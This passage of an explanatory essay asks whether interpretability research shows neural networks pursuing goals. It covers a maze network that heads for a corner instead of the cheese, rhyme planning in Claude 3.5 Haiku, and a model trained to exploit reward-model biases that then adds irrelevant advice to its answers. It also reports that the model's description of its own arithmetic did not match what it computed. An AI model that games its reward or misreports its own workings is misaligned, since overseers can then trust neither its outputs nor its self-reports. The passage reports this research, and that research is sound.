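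In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim passes on an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. Hall argues that once each number acts for itself, Levin is no longer studying the familiar algorithm, and that researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. This is a fair criticism of the claim that old programs have hidden abilities. It has less force against the paper, which openly reports changes to the programs.

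The sorting study shows that people can read every line of a program without foreseeing what it will do. In some mixtures, one kind of cell sorted upward and the other downward. These arrays settled with 38 to 74 percent of their cells in ascending order, although neither rule sorts toward a partly ordered array.

### Cheese or the corner

A neural network is harder to understand than a sorting rule, even for someone who has a complete copy of it. It consists of numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs score well. Anyone with the weights can calculate exactly what the network will do with a given input. This person knows the mechanism in two of the three senses, because they have the list of parts and can predict the behavior perfectly, but they don't understand how the parts produce it.

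*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that another group had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, so "reach the cheese" and "go to the top right" described the network's behavior about equally well, just as "seek food" and "seek attractant" do for a cell in a gradient of aspartate.

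When the cheese was moved away from the corner, separating the two goals, the network went to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and to neither in a few. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. They predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4 percent of the time using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 percent of the time. They concluded that the network has several goals and that which one it pursues depends on the maze.

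Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network. About halfway through, its activity takes the form of 128 grids of numbers, which correspond roughly to maps of the maze. In 11 of the grids, high values marked the location of the cheese. When they replaced the numbers in these 11 grids with numbers from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the numbers came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place.

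Changing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network toward a place the researchers chose. The method worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

Mini and colleagues call these grids goal representations, but a network trained to *avoid* cheese would also need to track where the cheese was. The grids store a location, and later parts of the network make that location a destination, as a torpedo's wiring does with the source of a sound. The edits are good evidence that this network uses the stored location as a destination, at least sometimes.

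### Planning a rhyme

Language models write text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. A model writing a rhyming couplet might look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it might choose the rhyme earlier and write the line to end with it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that imitates Haiku using 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognizable idea such as a word or a place. They traced which features affected which others, then tested the result by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

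Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a different line that ended in "habit". The "rabbit" features also affected the words in between, such as "like", which leads into the comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for an unrelated word, "rabbit" or "green", at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time.

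These experiments covered a single model and a small number of poems, and features for a planned word appeared in only about half of them. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They divide planning into forward planning, in which a model forms a representation of a later word, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the later one.

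To change a planned rhyme from "-ing" to "-ight", they calculated

*s* = 1.5 × (average activity after "-ight" lines − average activity after "-ing" lines)

and added *s* to the model's activity at a single position near the end of the first line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most of the words changed, not just the rhyme.

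Maar and colleagues tested models for backward planning. They took second lines that a model had written for poems, removed the last word, and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, even though nothing now indicated that the line came from a poem, because the earlier words in the line already led up to the rhyme.

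The same two parts appear in a model's answers to questions. A model that is about to answer "an elephant" has to write "an" first, so the later word seems to explain the earlier one. The experiments point to an earlier cause rather than backward causation. A representation of the answer is present by the end of the question, and changing it alters both the noun and the choice between "a" and "an".

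Okasha's proposal gives more reason to attribute a goal to these models than to *E. coli*, since an inner state represents the end of the line and helps produce the words that lead to it. The goal is small, though, and lasts for a line or a sentence. A researcher could test how persistent it is by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and seeing whether the model still ended it with "rabbit".

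Lindsey and colleagues also studied a language model that other researchers had deliberately given a longer-lasting goal. Language models are often trained with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. These other researchers trained the language model on invented reports that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then rewarded it for satisfying some of those biases. It began to satisfy others as well, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a list of tricks.

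One feature that represented these biases was active in all 100 short conversations Lindsey and colleagues tried, but in only 1 of 100 cases when they presented the same text without the conversation format. In one conversation about law schools, the model added irrelevant advice to call the emergency services in 42 percent of its answers and advice to vote in 56 percent. Suppressing this and related features reduced these figures to 6 percent and 0.

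The model's tendency to recommend chocolate, by contrast, came mostly from connections that bypassed the bias features, as if training had also produced a habit of mentioning chocolate whenever food came up. Dickinson had to infer from a rat's behavior whether its lever-pressing was a habit, but Lindsey and colleagues could look for the two pathways directly, and they found that both contributed to one answer. When they suppressed the bias features, the model recommended vegetables for soup instead of chocolate, so the goal still affected the answer.

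### How far the biological cases are a guide

Goal-directed and mechanistic explanations are compatible in these systems, as they are in *E. coli*. "The line is heading for 'rabbit'" and "these features were active at the line break" can both be true, and the experiments that support one support the other. As in the earlier cases, a goal does not have to be stored anywhere. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the word it is about to rhyme with, while nothing in a bubble-sorting array represents sorted order, yet both reach their end from many starting points.

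The maker's intention is a poor guide to what a network will pursue. The people who trained the maze network wanted it to find cheese, but it often went to the corner. This complicates Jaeger's (2023) argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while algorithms get theirs from outside. He is right that none of these systems makes its own parts. Reaching the cheese also does nothing for the network's survival, since its weights stay on a disk either way. But training gave the network a tendency that nobody had specified, and researchers had to discover it by experiment, as they would with an animal.

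Training, like natural selection, favors whatever has led to success, so a tendency can exist because of its past effects. It also leaves the same ambiguity about function. Heading for the corner and heading for the cheese earned the same reward as long as the two coincided, so the network's history gives no reason to call one rather than the other its function. Researchers have a much better chance of knowing that history than biologists do, since they can record every maze the network trained on, while biologists have to reconstruct the surroundings in which *E. coli* evolved. A designer chose the blue-shooting robot's behavior, so it has no such history.

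Biologists can also rely more on an organism's usual surroundings than people who study language models can on a model's. A sudden rise in serine counts as a sign of a richer patch because, outside the laboratory, it usually is one. A language model's usual surroundings are much less clear, because people use the same model to write poems, answer medical questions and correct code. A goal that fits its behavior in one setting may therefore predict its behavior poorly in another. Biologists have the same problem with some animals, such as the insects that lay their eggs on cars.

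The largest difference from the biological cases is that the models are less well understood. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing. They compare their position to that of biologists with a new microscope. They have one advantage over biologists studying living cells, because they can repeat an input exactly and change any internal value.

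Researchers cannot fill the gaps in their account of a language model by asking it how it works. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the total and another computed the last digit. But when the model was asked how it had done this, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Biologists can replace the word "memory", as applied to *E. coli*, with an account of methyl groups on receptors. Researchers cannot yet fully replace "planning" in a language model this way, though they can name some of the features involved and show that changing them changes the line the model writes.
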